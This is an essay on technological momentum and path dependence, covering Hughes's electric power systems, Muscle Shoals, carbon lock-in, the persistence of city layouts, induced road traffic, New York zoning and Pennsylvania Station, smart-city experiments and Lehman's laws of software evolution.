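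Luck and the needs of the US Navy probably influenced which keyboard and which reactor prevailed, but nobody has shown that either was clearly worse than the alternatives available then. Large avoidable errors may still exist, particularly where people cannot compare the options or where nobody can profit from organising a switch. Proving such an error requires evidence of how the rejected alternative would have performed, which is usually missing.

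A technology can be hard to leave even if it is not inferior to the alternatives. A typist with twenty years' practice on QWERTY would lose weeks of work by switching to Dvorak's layout, whether it is 5 per cent faster or no faster. Staying with QWERTY may be reasonable on economic grounds, but she is in this position because of a choice other people made before she was born. If her needs change, she will still lose those weeks by switching.

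## How do large infrastructures gain momentum?

A typist can leave QWERTY by changing only her own habits, but an electricity company that wants a different voltage has to consider its generators, its customers' appliances, the engineers it has trained and the lenders who paid for the equipment. The historian Thomas Hughes, who coined the term "technological momentum", spent much of his career studying such systems. His *Networks of Power* (1983) compares the spread of electricity in the United States, Britain and Germany.

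In a 1987 essay described in The New Atlantis (2015), Hughes counted organisations, laws and natural resources as parts of a system, along with machinery. *Thomas Hughes on electric power as a sociotechnical system* (2020) summarises his view that social pressures and technical possibilities together decide how a system develops; he did not think that such systems drive themselves.

### System builders

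*Reconfiguration, Contestation, and Decline* (Sovacool, Lovell and Ting, 2018) lists Hughes's overlapping phases as invention, expansion, growth, momentum and style. Hughes used "style" to mean the local character of a technology. For example, European cars of the 1950s were small partly because governments taxed engines by horsepower.

Different people take the lead as a system grows. In *The System Must Be First*, a chapter of his book *American Genesis*, Hughes described how inventors such as Thomas Edison solved the main technical problems of electric light. Managers then built the organisations that let it expand, and financiers later raised the money to join local companies into regional networks. Hughes called such people *system builders*.

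His main example of a manager was Samuel Insull, who came from England in 1881, aged 21, to be Edison's secretary. In 1892 Insull took over a small electricity company in Chicago. Within three decades he had absorbed about twenty others, and by the mid-1920s his companies supplied about an eighth of the electricity and gas used in the United States.

Insull treated engineering, law and finance as one job. He was among the first to put steam turbines in power stations. A turbine produced far more power than an older engine, so each station needed a larger area to serve. He used his political influence to enlarge the district where his company could operate. He also called for the state rather than the city to regulate electricity, so that his lines could cross the city limits. Investors trusted his management and lent to his companies at lower interest, which made the electricity cheaper.

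In Hughes's terms, the city limits had become a *reverse salient*, a part of a system that lags behind and holds back the whole. He explained in an American Heritage interview, *We Get the Technology We Deserve*, that he took the phrase from a teacher's account of the battle of Verdun. Commanders concentrate on the stretch of the front that has fallen behind, and inventors do much the same. Edison's lamp filaments burned out too quickly, which held up the rest of his lighting system until he had better ones.

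Improving one part of a system often leaves another part inadequate. Hughes (1991), in *From Deterministic Dynamos to Seamless-Web Systems*, gave the example of the ship's compass. Shipbuilders replaced wooden hulls with iron ones and installed electric motors, and both changes disturbed the magnetic compass. The error mattered more to navies as their guns gained range. By the eve of the First World War, Elmer Sperry and other inventors had introduced the gyrocompass, which relies on the earth's rotation instead of its magnetism. The people who ordered iron hulls had not intended to prompt a search for a new compass. A system can keep growing through such repairs without an overall plan.

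### Why utilities expand

Insull could not store electricity economically, so he had to build enough plant for the busiest moment of the year. In Chicago that was a dark December afternoon, when people switched on their lights while the factories and trams were still running. Much of the plant stood idle overnight, but the company still paid interest on it. Utilities measure this problem with the *load factor*, which is average use divided by peak use.

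Suppose the homes in a town use 10 megawatts for six hours every evening and 2 megawatts for the other eighteen hours. They use 96 megawatt-hours a day, or 4 megawatts on average, so the load factor (average load divided by peak load) is 40 per cent. If the power company pays $2,400 a day in interest on its 10-megawatt station, it has to recover $25 on each megawatt-hour.

Now the company connects a factory that uses 6 megawatts for sixteen hours a day, all outside the evening peak. Sales double to 192 megawatt-hours a day, the load factor rises to 80 per cent, and the interest falls to $12.50 per megawatt-hour. The company hasn't bought another generator, so it can offer the factory a low price and still charge the homes less than before.

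Joining two districts also reduces the generating capacity they need if they use the most power at different times. An office district might use 10 megawatts by day and 2 in the evening, and a residential one the reverse. They would need 20 megawatts of capacity with separate power stations, but only 12 with a shared one.

Hughes thought this search for varied customers was a major cause of the growth of technological systems, and that critics missed it when they blamed only greed and the drive for monopoly. The two explanations are compatible, since Insull did build a monopoly, but an engineer with no interest in monopoly would have recommended expansion on the same arithmetic. The arithmetic does not justify unlimited growth, because a new customer who uses power at the peak hour requires new plant. After the Second World War, Americans bought so many air conditioners that hot summer days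 brought a new peak in demand.

### Momentum

Hughes explained in the 1987 essay what he meant by a system's momentum. Its machines and organisations give it mass, its goals give it direction, and its rate of growth resembles velocity. He added that systems acquire momentum but do not become autonomous, even when mature.

Large infrastructures gain momentum partly from the people who work on them. The Society Pages describes how firms commit money to factories and individuals commit themselves to careers. The United States had 45,000 engineers in 1900 and 230,000 in 1930. Most electrical engineers worked for large companies from the start of the profession. Those companies hired professors as consultants, gave equipment to their laboratories and influenced what they taught, so graduates arrived trained in the problems of the existing system.

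Research tends to follow the same course. Hughes distinguished *conservative* inventions, which correct weak points in an established system, from *radical* ones, which begin a new system. Big firms are much better at conservative inventions, and some of their managers recognize this. One corporation encouraged an inventor, a friend of Hughes's, to leave, and then paid for him to set up a workshop away from its bureaucracy.

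Insull's fall is good evidence that a system can outlast the person who built it. He had borrowed heavily to keep control of his companies, and after share prices collapsed in the Depression, his bankers forced him out in 1932. He resigned from more than sixty corporations. A jury later acquitted him of fraud, but he never returned to the business. The gas and electricity companies he had managed all survived.

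### Muscle Shoals

In his 1994 essay *Technological Momentum*, Hughes used a dam in Alabama to show how equipment can outlive its purpose. In 1916, Congress authorised President Woodrow Wilson to build factories for nitrates, which are used in explosives and fertiliser, because German submarines threatened the country's supply from Chile. In 1918, the government began building a large dam at Muscle Shoals, on the Tennessee River, to power two nitrate plants.

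The war ended that November. Builders completed the main nitrate plant in January 1919, according to American Heritage, and the dam did not generate electricity until September 1925, according to Encyclopedia of Alabama's *Wilson Dam and Reservoir*. The whole project cost $130 million.

In 1921 the War Department invited bids for the Muscle Shoals project as surplus property. *Digest of the Statements Made on Muscle Shoals Propositions* records that John Weeks, the Secretary of War, was unwilling to scrap the second nitrate plant and considered finishing the dam to sell its power. The carmaker Henry Ford offered $5 million and promised an industrial city that would eventually employ a million people. The House Committee on Military Affairs' *Muscle Shoals* (1924) accompanied a bill to sell Ford the nitrate plants and lease him the dams.

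Senator George Norris of Nebraska wanted public ownership and led the opposition to Ford's bid. According to TVA, he called it "the greatest gift ever bestowed upon mortal man since salvation was made free". Ford withdrew in 1924. Congress approved a plan for public operation in 1928, but President Calvin Coolidge stopped it, and his successor Herbert Hoover vetoed another in 1931.

Franklin Roosevelt signed a much broader version in May 1933. It created the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federal corporation, and directed it to take over and operate the dam and the nitrate plants. The TVA used the idle nitrate works to develop and make fertiliser. It made the dam part of a chain of dams along the river that generated power, controlled floods and improved navigation.

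Hughes compared the dam to a magnetic field that attracted plans suited to it. The comparison works well for the 1920s, when Ford and Norris agreed that somebody should use the power but disagreed about nearly everything else. Once taxpayers had spent the $130 million, the river supplied the energy free, so even people who regretted the project had reason to finish it.

But the dam's ownership still had to be settled. According to *Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA)*, it stayed in public hands because nobody made an acceptable private offer and because progressive legislators such as Norris fought to keep it public. Two presidents then blocked public operation before a third approved it. Momentum explains why the project survived the loss of its first purpose, but its new purpose depended on politics.

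Skills can outlive their purpose too. In a 1969 article, Hughes traced a group of chemists and engineers at the German company BASF who had learned to make ammonia at very high pressure, largely for wartime explosives. When peace reduced the demand, they applied the same methods to making methanol and then petrol from coal. Cheap oil made that petrol uncompetitive, and in 1933 IG Farben, the combine that BASF had joined, obtained a guaranteed price for it from the Nazi government. The specialists and their managers had themselves looked for a new use for these skills, and then for a government to pay for it.

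### Reverse adaptation

Winner called this adjustment of ends to means "reverse adaptation", and in *Autonomous Technology* he explained why large systems are prone to it. When many parts depend on each other, an interruption anywhere can stop the whole system. Managers therefore try to control whatever they rely on, including suppliers, laws and customers. Even the original purpose may become a problem, because the public could change it or the system could fulfil it and have nothing left to do.

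Winner described each of his five patterns in a sentence whose subject is "the system," which leaves it unclear who is acting. One test is his own question of whether it would make any difference if people with other beliefs were in charge.

Galbraith argued that large firms escape market pressure by buying their suppliers, becoming big enough to dictate prices, and signing long contracts, preferably with the state. Ford owned mines and railways, and Insull bought his competitors. The pursuit of profit explains most of this behavior. Electricity supply adds a technical reason, because generation has to match consumption at every moment, so a public operator would also want to coordinate the power stations from one control room.

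Large systems also influence the governments that are supposed to regulate them, as American railways and oil companies often did. Winner's best examples were public bodies such as the Army Corps of Engineers, which has no shareholders, so profit cannot be the only motive. But officials still have budgets and careers to protect. This influence is poor evidence that the systems are autonomous, since it is often possible to find out who lobbied for what.

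After the moon landings, NASA searched for a new mission by proposing one project after another. Winner thought the underlying argument was always that the country should not break up the team. The dam at Muscle Shoals supports his view, because people with opposing interests all made plans for it. Yet the search for a new mission often fails. NASA's share of federal spending fell from over 4 per cent in 1966 to about 1 per cent in 1975. In 1971, Congress stopped funding an American supersonic airliner, another of Winner's examples.

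Winner also argued that large systems create the needs they serve. In his view, people who want an automatic garage door really do want one, but partly because a company needed them to. Insull opened an "Electric Shop" in 1909 to raise demand for electricity at slack hours by selling appliances such as irons and fans.

Public ownership made surprisingly little difference. Opponents of private utilities like Insull's created the TVA, but it too set low prices to encourage people to use more electricity, and a federal agency founded alongside it lent households money for refrigerators and cookers. Both owners had expensive plant to pay for. This similarity is the best evidence for Winner's thesis, although many farm families had good reasons to want a refrigerator.

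In the last pattern, an organisation finds a crisis that justifies its expansion. Winner accused the Department of Defense of finding a new "gap" in the nation's defences whenever interest in its projects declined. He also noted that power companies advertised luxury appliances while warning of an energy shortage. Outsiders seldom have the information to check such warnings, so the accusation is hard to test too. Winner accepted that a shortage might be real, and managers can also believe forecasts that turn out wrong. The TVA planned seventeen nuclear reactors because it expected demand to grow rapidly, but growth slowed and it finished only seven. Its losses on the others suggest misjudgement more than deceit.

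### Carbon lock-in

Gregory Unruh, a scholar of business and the environment, combined Arthur's increasing returns with Hughes's systems in *Understanding carbon lock-in* (2000). He wanted to explain why industrial economies kept burning fossil fuels when cleaner technologies were available and sometimes looked cheaper. He argued that technologies, firms, users and government rules had developed together and now supported one another, a combination he called a *techno-institutional complex*.

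Electricity is one example of an infrastructure that gained momentum. Regulators allowed a utility to earn a set return on the money it invested, so building power stations was a safe way to increase its profits. Larger stations made electricity cheaper, and customers bought more appliances. Regulators then approved another station because demand had risen.

Cars gained momentum in a similar way. Good roads made a car more useful, and drivers paid fuel taxes, which the US government began to reserve for highways in 1956. Families moved to suburbs that they could reach only by car and then voted for more roads. Garages, insurers and oil companies also came to depend on people driving.

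Each participant may be acting sensibly. A commuter in a suburb without buses needs a car, and a politician who neglects the roads may lose the commuter's vote. An electric car in 2000 therefore had to compete with petrol stations, trained mechanics and tax rules as well as the petrol engine. Unruh did not claim this would last for ever. Mass production has since made solar panels much cheaper, so increasing returns can also work against the established system.

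*Committed emissions* are a part of carbon lock-in that is fairly easy to measure. They are the carbon dioxide that existing equipment will release if its owners run it for its normal life. A coal-fired power station that emits 4 million tonnes a year and has thirty years left will emit 120 million tonnes. If its owner closes it after ten more years, it will emit only 40 million.

Dan Tong and colleagues (2019) estimated how much carbon dioxide the world's existing power stations, factories, vehicles and buildings would emit after 2018 over the rest of their lives. If owners kept using them as they had in the past, running power stations for about forty years, the total would be 658 billion tonnes, roughly eighteen years of fossil-fuel emissions at the 2018 rate. Other assumptions about lifetimes and hours of use gave totals from 226 to 1,479 billion tonnes.

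In 2022, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change gave a nearly identical central figure of 660 billion tonnes, with a range of 460 to 890 billion. It compared this with the total of about 510 billion tonnes that the world could emit from all sources before reaching net zero on a path that limits warming to 1.5°C. On those figures, halting all new construction would not have been enough to stay on that path unless existing infrastructure was also closed early, used less or fitted with carbon capture.

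"Committed" is too strong a word for these emissions, because they depend on decisions that owners and governments have not yet made. Nothing physical forces a power station to run for forty years. But the estimate counts only equipment, and leaves out the tax rules, skills and suburbs that might lead people to replace an old petrol car with a new petrol one. These were central to Unruh's argument.

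### Is momentum another name for determinism?

Hughes's view that a mature system shapes society more than society shapes it may seem to revive technological determinism. The strongest objections come from historians and sociologists who think that social groups shape technology throughout its life. Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker studied the nineteenth-century bicycle, which racers, tourists, women and older men wanted for different purposes. They concluded that the winning design reflected the relative power of these groups and was not simply the best machine.

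The metaphor is open to a similar objection. A moving object continues without a push, but an electricity company would soon stop if people no longer worked for it, lent it money or paid their bills. Describing the company as having momentum can hide the fact that people are still choosing to do these things.

Hughes agreed with much of this. He edited the 1987 collection in which Pinch and Bijker's study appeared, and his history of London's electricity supply is a good argument against determinism. Early in the twentieth century, Greater London had 65 electricity companies and authorities, 70 generating stations and ten frequencies. Electricity was expensive, and Londoners used little of it compared with people in Chicago.

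British engineers were well trained and could buy the same equipment as their American and German counterparts, so if technology alone had shaped electricity supply, London's system should have looked much more like Chicago's. Hughes traced the difference to Parliament, which from 1882 had passed laws that kept supply within local authority boundaries, because the British valued local government and wanted it to keep control. The engineers complained that many of these boundaries were "of medieval ecclesiastical origin".

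In the 1994 essay, Hughes replied that social choices have most influence on a young system, while a mature one has more influence on society. He accepted neither side's theory for the whole life of a system. Early choices also remain in the equipment, so much of technology's apparent force comes from earlier decisions. Paprika!'s *Building on Momentum* quotes his remark that durable artefacts "project into the future" the social character they acquired when people made them.

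This reply is reasonable, but it risks becoming circular. If historians call a system mature because it resists change, then the claim that mature systems resist change is true by definition. Historians need to measure maturity in some other way, such as by the money invested, the remaining life of the equipment or the number of specialists. Resistance also has limits. Hirsh and Sovacool, in *Technological Systems and Momentum Change*, describe how the American electric utility system, a standard case of momentum, changed massively over three decades.

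Some writers come closer to determinism than Hughes did. *Momentum*, an essay on the university website of the philosopher Andrew Feenberg, rejects determinism for technology in general but holds that large technical systems have "deterministic features". Winner came closer still. He granted that people are always at the controls in principle, but thought this meant less and less in practice.

His account of the five patterns is more cautious. He wrote that they are not universal and that people sometimes still follow the usual order of choosing an end and then finding the means. He also rejected Ellul's prediction that technology would eventually bring everything under the control of a central state. He argued that several large systems would each be strong enough to resist central control because their managers would want to keep running their own operations.

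## Why do cities keep following old decisions?

A city can keep the shape that a canoe route or a tramway gave it long after the canoes and trams have gone. Samuel Insull's electricity companies had managers who wanted them to grow, but nobody manages a city in that sense. Its homes, shops and offices belong to thousands of separate owners, who could in principle sell and move elsewhere.

### What holds a city in place

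Buildings last a long time, and keeping one is often profitable even if nobody would build it today. An owner will demolish an old warehouse only if a new building would be worth more than the old one plus the cost of construction. Most cities therefore change plot by plot.

Streets outlast buildings. One owner can replace a house, but moving a street means redrawing every plot along it and digging up the water mains and sewers underneath. Within days of the Great Fire of London in 1666, Christopher Wren proposed a new city of broad avenues. The fire had destroyed most of the houses inside the walls, but their owners still held the land, and the City could not afford to buy them out. It widened some streets but rebuilt largely on the medieval plan.

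People also settle where others already live, because employers need workers and shops need customers. This is a form of increasing returns. Michaels and Rauch (2014) give a simple model of it in a draft of *Resetting the Urban Network*. Suppose working in a town adds 15 to what a person can produce, and working beside a good harbour adds 10. In an inland town, each resident produces 15. Anyone who moved alone to the empty harbour would produce only 10, so nobody moves, although they would all produce 25 if they moved together. If the harbour added 20, people would start to move there even alone.

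A city should shrink as its old buildings wear out if they are all that keeps people there, but it can last indefinitely if people choose to live there to be near each other.

### Towns at the rapids

In *Portage and Path Dependence*, Bleakley and Lin (2012) studied American towns that had lost their original purpose. Many began at *portages*, where traders had to take their boats or cargo overland past rapids. Richmond, Virginia, grew up at the falls of the James River, where small boats brought tobacco down from inland farms and ocean-going ships could come no further up. Canals and railways made such stops unnecessary in the nineteenth century. The average county at one of these sites had 13.1 per cent of the water-transport jobs along its river in 1880, but only 2.6 per cent by 1930.

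Rivers in the south-eastern United States tend to have their last rapids at the *fall line*, where the uplands meet the coastal plain. To avoid counting only the successes, Bleakley and Lin marked where 53 rivers cross this line, whether or not they knew of an early trading town there. They then compared places within 15 miles of a crossing with other places in the same river basin.

In 2000, counties near a crossing were about two and a half times as densely populated as comparable counties. The difference ranges from about 65 to 200 per cent, depending on the measure. Bleakley and Lin describe it as 50 to 110 per cent, but those figures are unconverted differences in logarithms.

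Town size also fits the explanation. A river that drains more land would once have brought more goods to the falls, and a 10 per cent larger area upstream goes with about 4 per cent higher population density there today. Augusta, Georgia, stands on the large Savannah River. The next river along is the much smaller Ogeechee. Louisville, the town at its falls, was briefly the state capital but has roughly a tenth of Augusta's population. The Mississippi has no rapids where it crosses the fall line, and no city grew up there.

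These towns' lead over other places was larger in 1950–2000 than in 1790–1870. If old buildings were sustaining the towns, the towns should have been in decline by the late twentieth century. In 1990, fewer than 15 per cent of their houses were more than fifty years old, compared with 20 per cent elsewhere in the region. They also did not have unusually many roads or railways for their population. Bleakley and Lin concluded that the portages had determined where people would gather, and that people kept coming because others were there. They could not rule out some lasting asset that they had failed to measure.

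They doubted that this had done much harm. In their view, moving Richmond a few miles along the James would bring little benefit because the neighbouring sites are so similar. But river cities pay for bridges and flood defences, even though almost none still uses its river for shipping. The method also depends on comparing similar sites, so it was unlikely to uncover a very bad location.

The main evidence against path dependence in cities comes from Japan. The economists Donald Davis and David Weinstein found in 2002 that Japanese cities soon returned to their earlier growth trends after being bombed in the Second World War. Bleakley and Lin suggest that Japan's mountains leave few good sites, so people would have chosen the same ones again. Or the cities may have recovered because the bombs destroyed buildings but not people's title to land or their expectation that neighbours would return.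 In that case, path dependence would also predict the recovery.

### Roman towns in France and Britain

Michaels and Rauch found a disaster severe enough to remove those expectations as well. Rome had built similar towns in France and Britain. When its last legions left Britain around 410, order collapsed, and from 450 to about 600 the British towns did not function as towns. Many French towns survived under the Franks.

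The researchers divided the land into one-kilometre squares and calculated how much more likely a square was to contain a later town if it was near a Roman town. From the early Middle Ages until about 1700, this ratio was roughly three times as high in France as in Britain. Today, 16 of the 20 largest cities in France are near a Roman town, compared with only 3 of the 20 largest in Britain.

The Romans chose many town sites for access to their roads, which the army used in all weathers. In the Middle Ages the roads decayed, boats improved, and access to the sea became more valuable. When the British started building towns again, they put more of them on the coast or on navigable rivers leading to it. These medieval towns were about two and a half times as likely as Britain's Roman towns to have such access. In France the proportion with coastal access hardly changed, and towns such as Dijon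 and Chartres stayed where they were. Michaels and Rauch found in a 2013 draft that 42 per cent of French townspeople still lived without good coastal access in 1700, compared with 13 per cent in Britain.

Bishops may help explain why Roman towns survived more often in France than in Britain, because they maintained local services after the empire fell. French towns that had a bishop in the fourth century were much more likely to survive than those without one, which survived about as often as towns in Britain. Surviving walls and roads do not seem to explain the difference. In Britain, they made new towns more likely to return to Roman sites, which narrowed the gap with France.

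This persistence probably slowed urban growth. In both countries, towns with coastal access in 1200 grew almost 10 per cent faster per century over the next 600 years, which compounds to a difference of around 70 per cent. The 2014 draft estimated that the larger French towns would have had 23 to 29 per cent more people in 1800 if they had all had coastal access. If only towns within 25 kilometres of a suitable site had moved, the gain would have been 10 to 12 per cent. The smaller estimate is more useful, because an inland town such as Dijon would have become a different town, serving different farms, if it had moved to the coast.

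Even the 10 per cent figure measures urban population, and some of those people might have moved from other towns without becoming much better off. In the published article, Michaels and Rauch (2017) say more cautiously that towns without access missed opportunities for growth. The French also partly remedied the problem by digging canals, more than 1,880 kilometres of which still exist.

### Vanished streetcars

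An early version of *Vestiges of Transit* (Brooks and Lutz, 2011) reports that Los Angeles had one of the largest urban rail networks in the world by the 1910s. The rail companies had stopped building new lines by 1922, and the last streetcar ran in 1963. In 1971 the critic Reyner Banham wrote that to treat the streetcars as still important was to ignore "observable facts" (cited in City Monitor's account of the research).

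In *Long Dead Streetcars Still Shape L.A. Neighborhoods* (Zócalo Public Square), Brooks and Lutz describe measuring the distance from each of Los Angeles County's 2.3 million properties to the old streetcar network. Neighbourhoods near the former stops are still noticeably denser. Brooks and Lutz (2019) found that this effect had not faded since the streetcars disappeared, whereas their 2016 draft reported that it had grown stronger.

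They pointed to zoning, the rules on what owners may build on each plot, after ruling out old buildings as the cause. Developers had put flats and shops near the stops, mostly before the city had comprehensive zoning. When officials drew up the rules, they tended to permit dense building where it already stood, and later developers followed those rules. In Seattle, Twinam traced individual plots from 1920 to 2015 and likewise found that early zoning had a sizeable long-run effect on land use.

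The UCLA Lewis Center (2019) notes that density in Los Angeles still follows the old streetcar stops more closely than it follows modern transit, and that zoning is now stricter than when the streetcars ran. The old corridors are not obviously bad places for flats, and buses took over many of the routes. The harm is more likely to come from zoning, which may prevent homes from clustering around new stations as they did around those of 1910. The Los Angeles research provides much better evidence that the old pattern persists than that it does harm.

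Bus rapid transit, which gives buses their own lanes, may also depend on old routes. Brooks and Denoeux (2023) trace how well it has worked in Bogotá and Jakarta to transport investments made a century earlier.

### The Boston fire

In November 1872, a fire destroyed 776 buildings in the centre of Boston. Richard Hornbeck and Daniel Keniston (2017), in *Creative Destruction*, used tax records of individual plots from 1867 to 1894 to study the aftermath. Owners put up more valuable buildings than the ones they had lost. Land values rose substantially in the burned area and on nearby plots that had not burned. The total gain in land value was comparable to the value of the buildings destroyed.

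A fire can have this effect because a better building also raises the value of neighbouring plots. Suppose ten old warehouses are worth $8,000 each. A modern one would be worth $15,000 but cost $10,000 to build, so no owner replaces a warehouse, since that would mean giving up $8,000 to gain $5,000. After a fire the owners have only empty plots, so they all rebuild to gain the $5,000. If each new warehouse adds $500 to the value of every other plot, each owner gains another $4,500 from the nine neighbours. Each property is then worth $9,500 after building costs, compared with $8,000 before the fire.

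The records support this explanation, because the gains after the great fire were larger than those after fires that burned single buildings. Old buildings had been holding Boston back even though the city was growing quickly. Of all these cases, Boston provides the most direct evidence that persistence was costly. The comparison leaves out the dead and the goods inside the warehouses, which were worth much more than the buildings, so it does not show that the fire did more good than harm.

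After the fire, Boston widened and extended some streets but kept most of its layout, and business stayed in the same part of the city. Buildings were easier to change than streets, and both were easier to change than the location of business.

### Roads and the traffic they create

A new road can produce the traffic that seems to justify the next one. Gilles Duranton and Matthew Turner (2011), in *The Fundamental Law of Road Congestion*, measured this effect in American metropolitan areas between 1983 and 2003. They wanted the *elasticity* of driving with respect to road space, which is roughly the percentage increase in vehicle-kilometres that follows a 1 per cent increase in lane-kilometres. (Ten kilometres of a four-lane road make 40 lane-kilometres.)

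Comparing cities directly could give the wrong answer, because governments build roads where they expect traffic. Duranton and Turner therefore looked for differences in road space that had nothing to do with modern demand. They used maps of the 1947 interstate highway plan, the railways of 1898, and the routes of explorers between 1835 and 1850. All three help predict where interstates run today, because later builders followed earlier routes.

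The same persistence is also a possible weakness, since an old railway might have shaped a city in ways that affect driving now. Duranton and Turner adjusted for population and geography to reduce this problem, and it helps that the three maps had such different purposes.

Their estimate for interstates was 1.03, so driving grew almost exactly in proportion to road space. Imagine a city with 1,000 lane-kilometres of interstate and 15 million vehicle-kilometres of driving on them each day, an average of 15,000 vehicles per lane. The city adds 10 per cent more road:

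| Elasticity | Daily driving afterwards (million vehicle-km) | Vehicles per lane per day |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no new traffic) | 15.0 | 13,600 |
| 0.5 | 15.7 | 14,300 |
| 1.03 (the estimate) | 16.5 | 15,000 |

With no new traffic, each lane would carry 9 per cent fewer vehicles, but the estimate implies that the lanes are as full as before. The extra driving came from residents who drove more, increased commercial traffic and people who moved to the area. Little of it came from other roads, so drivers on those roads got little relief.

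More public transport did not reduce driving either, probably because other drivers take the road space left by people who switch to buses and trains. Duranton and Turner thought charging drivers to use busy roads was a more promising way to reduce congestion.

A road that fills up again is not necessarily a waste, because the extra journeys are worth something to the people who make them. But it has failed if its purpose was to shorten the queue. A highway department that responds to each queue by adding lanes will always have a reason to build more, even if nobody there wants endless expansion. The result is an average over many cities and several years, so it does not mean that every new lane fills up, especially where the population is shrinking.

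### Zoning and Pennsylvania Station

New York has twice adopted citywide rules that influenced what owners built for decades. The first, in 1916, regulated the shape of buildings. The width of the street determined how high a wall could rise before the building had to step back to let in light. A tower that covered no more than a quarter of its plot could be any height. These rules produced the stepped "wedding cake" skyscrapers of the 1920s.

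The 1961 rules relied mainly on the *floor area ratio*, which limits a building's total floor space to a multiple of its plot's area. On a 10,000-square-foot plot, a ratio of 10 allows 100,000 square feet of floor space. The owner could build ten storeys over the whole plot or twenty over half of it.

Alexandros Washburn, a former chief urban designer of New York, blames this formula for the loss of Pennsylvania Station, a monumental railway terminal whose demolition began in October 1963. Common Edge's *An Urban Designer Wants to Civilize AI the Way Cities Create Citizens* describes his argument, which he uses as a warning about rules for AI. Under a ratio of 10, the low station used only a small part of the floor space the law allowed on its huge site, and a railroad in financial trouble could not leave the rest unused. In his account, the new rules made the demolition inevitable when they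 took effect on 15 December 1961, so later protests had no chance of stopping it.

The railroad's own plans predate the rules. In 1954 it gave the developer William Zeckendorf an option on the space above its tracks, on terms that involved demolishing the station building. A vast exhibition and trade centre, the "Palace of Progress", was proposed in 1955 but never built. In July 1961, five months before the rules took effect, newspapers reported a plan to build a new Madison Square Garden on the site.

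The formula cannot explain the deal of 1954. It might have influenced the Madison Square Garden scheme, because New York had adopted the rules in December 1960 and developers had seen drafts before then.

The temptation to build predated the new rules. The 1916 rules already allowed a fifty-storey tower over a quarter of the site, which would have had floor space equal to 12.5 times the area of the plot, more than a ratio of 10 allows. The station had been an underused site ever since Midtown land became expensive. It opened in 1910, so Common Edge is wrong to imply that it was a response to the 1916 rules.

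The railroad was losing money on passengers, and the Garden's developers offered it a free, smaller underground station and a quarter share in the new complex. The city also had no legal power to protect a privately owned landmark. The City Planning Commission held a hearing in January 1963, but only on whether to permit an arena of that size. New York passed its landmarks law in 1965, partly because of the outcry over the station. Washburn is right that the rules had narrowed the choice before the public noticed, but the lack of a landmarks law probably mattered more than the floor area ratio.

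The demolition of New York's Pennsylvania Station removed only what stood above the street. Trains still use the tracks and platforms of 1910, and the foundations of Madison Square Garden now stand among them, which makes the station much harder to enlarge.

### Cities as experiments

Governments sometimes try to design a new kind of city to avoid the constraints of an old one. The urban geographer Federico Cugurullo examined two such attempts in *Frankenstein Urbanism* (2021). He argued that their planners believed in an "urban equation", a set of parts that would produce a sustainable city if combined in the right proportions. Like Victor Frankenstein, the planners assembled the parts and got something they had not imagined.

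Masdar City, in Abu Dhabi, began in 2006 as a plan for a carbon-neutral settlement of about 50,000 people. It was also meant to provide the emirate with income after oil. Olmstead (2022), in a review of the book, explains that this second aim came to dominate, as planners judged technologies more by expected income than by environmental benefit. The original design replaced private cars with small driverless pods, but the city then hosted trials of Mitsubishi's electric cars, which brought in business and undermined the pods. Each project made sense as an investment, but together they did not produce the city that had been planned.

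Hong Kong's government promoted a "smart city", in which sensors and digital networks would help to run services, and left much of the work to private firms. The city had no single design to abandon, and Riccardo Giovanni Bruno (2024), in another review, describes the result as a sum of separate economic interests that pushed development in several directions at once. Cugurullo found that the smart city served wealthy districts and did not address existing inequalities.

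The two cases differ more than the shared metaphor suggests. In Hong Kong, nobody controlled the whole system. Masdar City had a state-owned developer with a master plan and ample money, but those in charge cared more about another goal. Abu Dhabi's government might reasonably say that it got much of what it wanted.

Cugurullo's larger warning is about what he calls autonomous cities, where AI systems monitor and coordinate urban life with little supervision. In *The rise of AI urbanism in post-smart cities*, Cugurullo, Caprotti and colleagues (2023) distinguish automation from autonomy. An automated train repeats a fixed route, while a self-driving car chooses its own. They apply the same distinction to government. In an ordinary smart city, officials use sensor data to make decisions. A "city brain", a type of large AI system now emerging in China, Malaysia and Saudi Arabia, can manage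 traffic across a city without waiting for officials to decide.

They add that such systems learn from records of past human decisions and so may repeat them. For instance, a program that predicts crime from old arrests can send the police back to the districts they already patrolled most. AI could become another way for a city to keep following its old decisions, and a less visible one than a street plan.

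But choosing a route is a narrow autonomy. Officials still decide whether a traffic system should favour buses or cars, and they can take it out of service. The danger is greater if they stop checking what it does or dismiss the staff who could do the work without it. Cugurullo and colleagues stress that these systems remain tied to human choices, and describe the autonomous city as a possible future.

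Cugurullo recommends closer monitoring of urban experiments, along with master plans that residents help to write. Bruno's review is almost wholly favourable, though he notes that the book offers readers tools for thinking instead of answers. Olmstead admired the fieldwork but found the conclusion ambiguous, and he asked how the argument would apply to more tightly regulated cities such as Helsinki and Montreal. The lack of a well-regulated city for comparison is a serious gap. It is hard to tell whether experiments in general produce disjointed cities or whether Cugurullo's two cases did so because their governments put profit first.

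## Why does software outlast its makers' control?

Many banks and government offices still run programs from the 1970s, even though software should be the easiest part of a large technical system to change. A city has to dig up the water mains to move a street, while a programmer can change a line of code in seconds and copy the result to a million machines for almost nothing.

Before changing old code, somebody has to find out what it does, who relies on it and what else will break. This usually costs more than typing the change, and the people who wrote the code have often retired.

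### Lehman's laws

In the late 1960s Meir Lehman, a researcher at IBM, began studying how the company developed its software. He and his colleague László Belady examined the records of each release of OS/360, IBM's mainframe operating system. Lehman later stated the patterns they found as laws of software evolution.

The laws apply to programs that serve a changing human activity. A payroll program, for example, is never finished, because governments change their taxes and firms change how they pay people. A programmer can finish a program that calculates square roots, since the definition of a square root will stay the same. Under Lehman's law of *continuing change*, as *Variability and Evolution in Systems of Systems* (2013) states it, people must continually adapt a system to its surroundings or it will become less and less satisfactory.

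According to his law of *increasing complexity*, each round of changes makes a program more complex unless somebody works to prevent it. A payroll programmer might add an exception for one region, then another for part-time staff. If there are ten such exceptions, and each may or may not apply to a given worker, there are 1,024 possible combinations, and nobody is likely to have tested them all.

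According to *Opportunities and Challenges Applying Functional Data Analysis*, most early studies supported the laws, but they mainly examined companies' private code and often looked at a single system. Results for open-source software have been more mixed. *Research trends in structural software complexity* (2016) describes a study of 108 fairly small open-source projects that measured how heavily the parts of each program depended on one another and how loosely related the contents of each part were. Complexity rose in one cluster of 38 projects, but the study as a whole suggests that a program can grow without becoming more complex.

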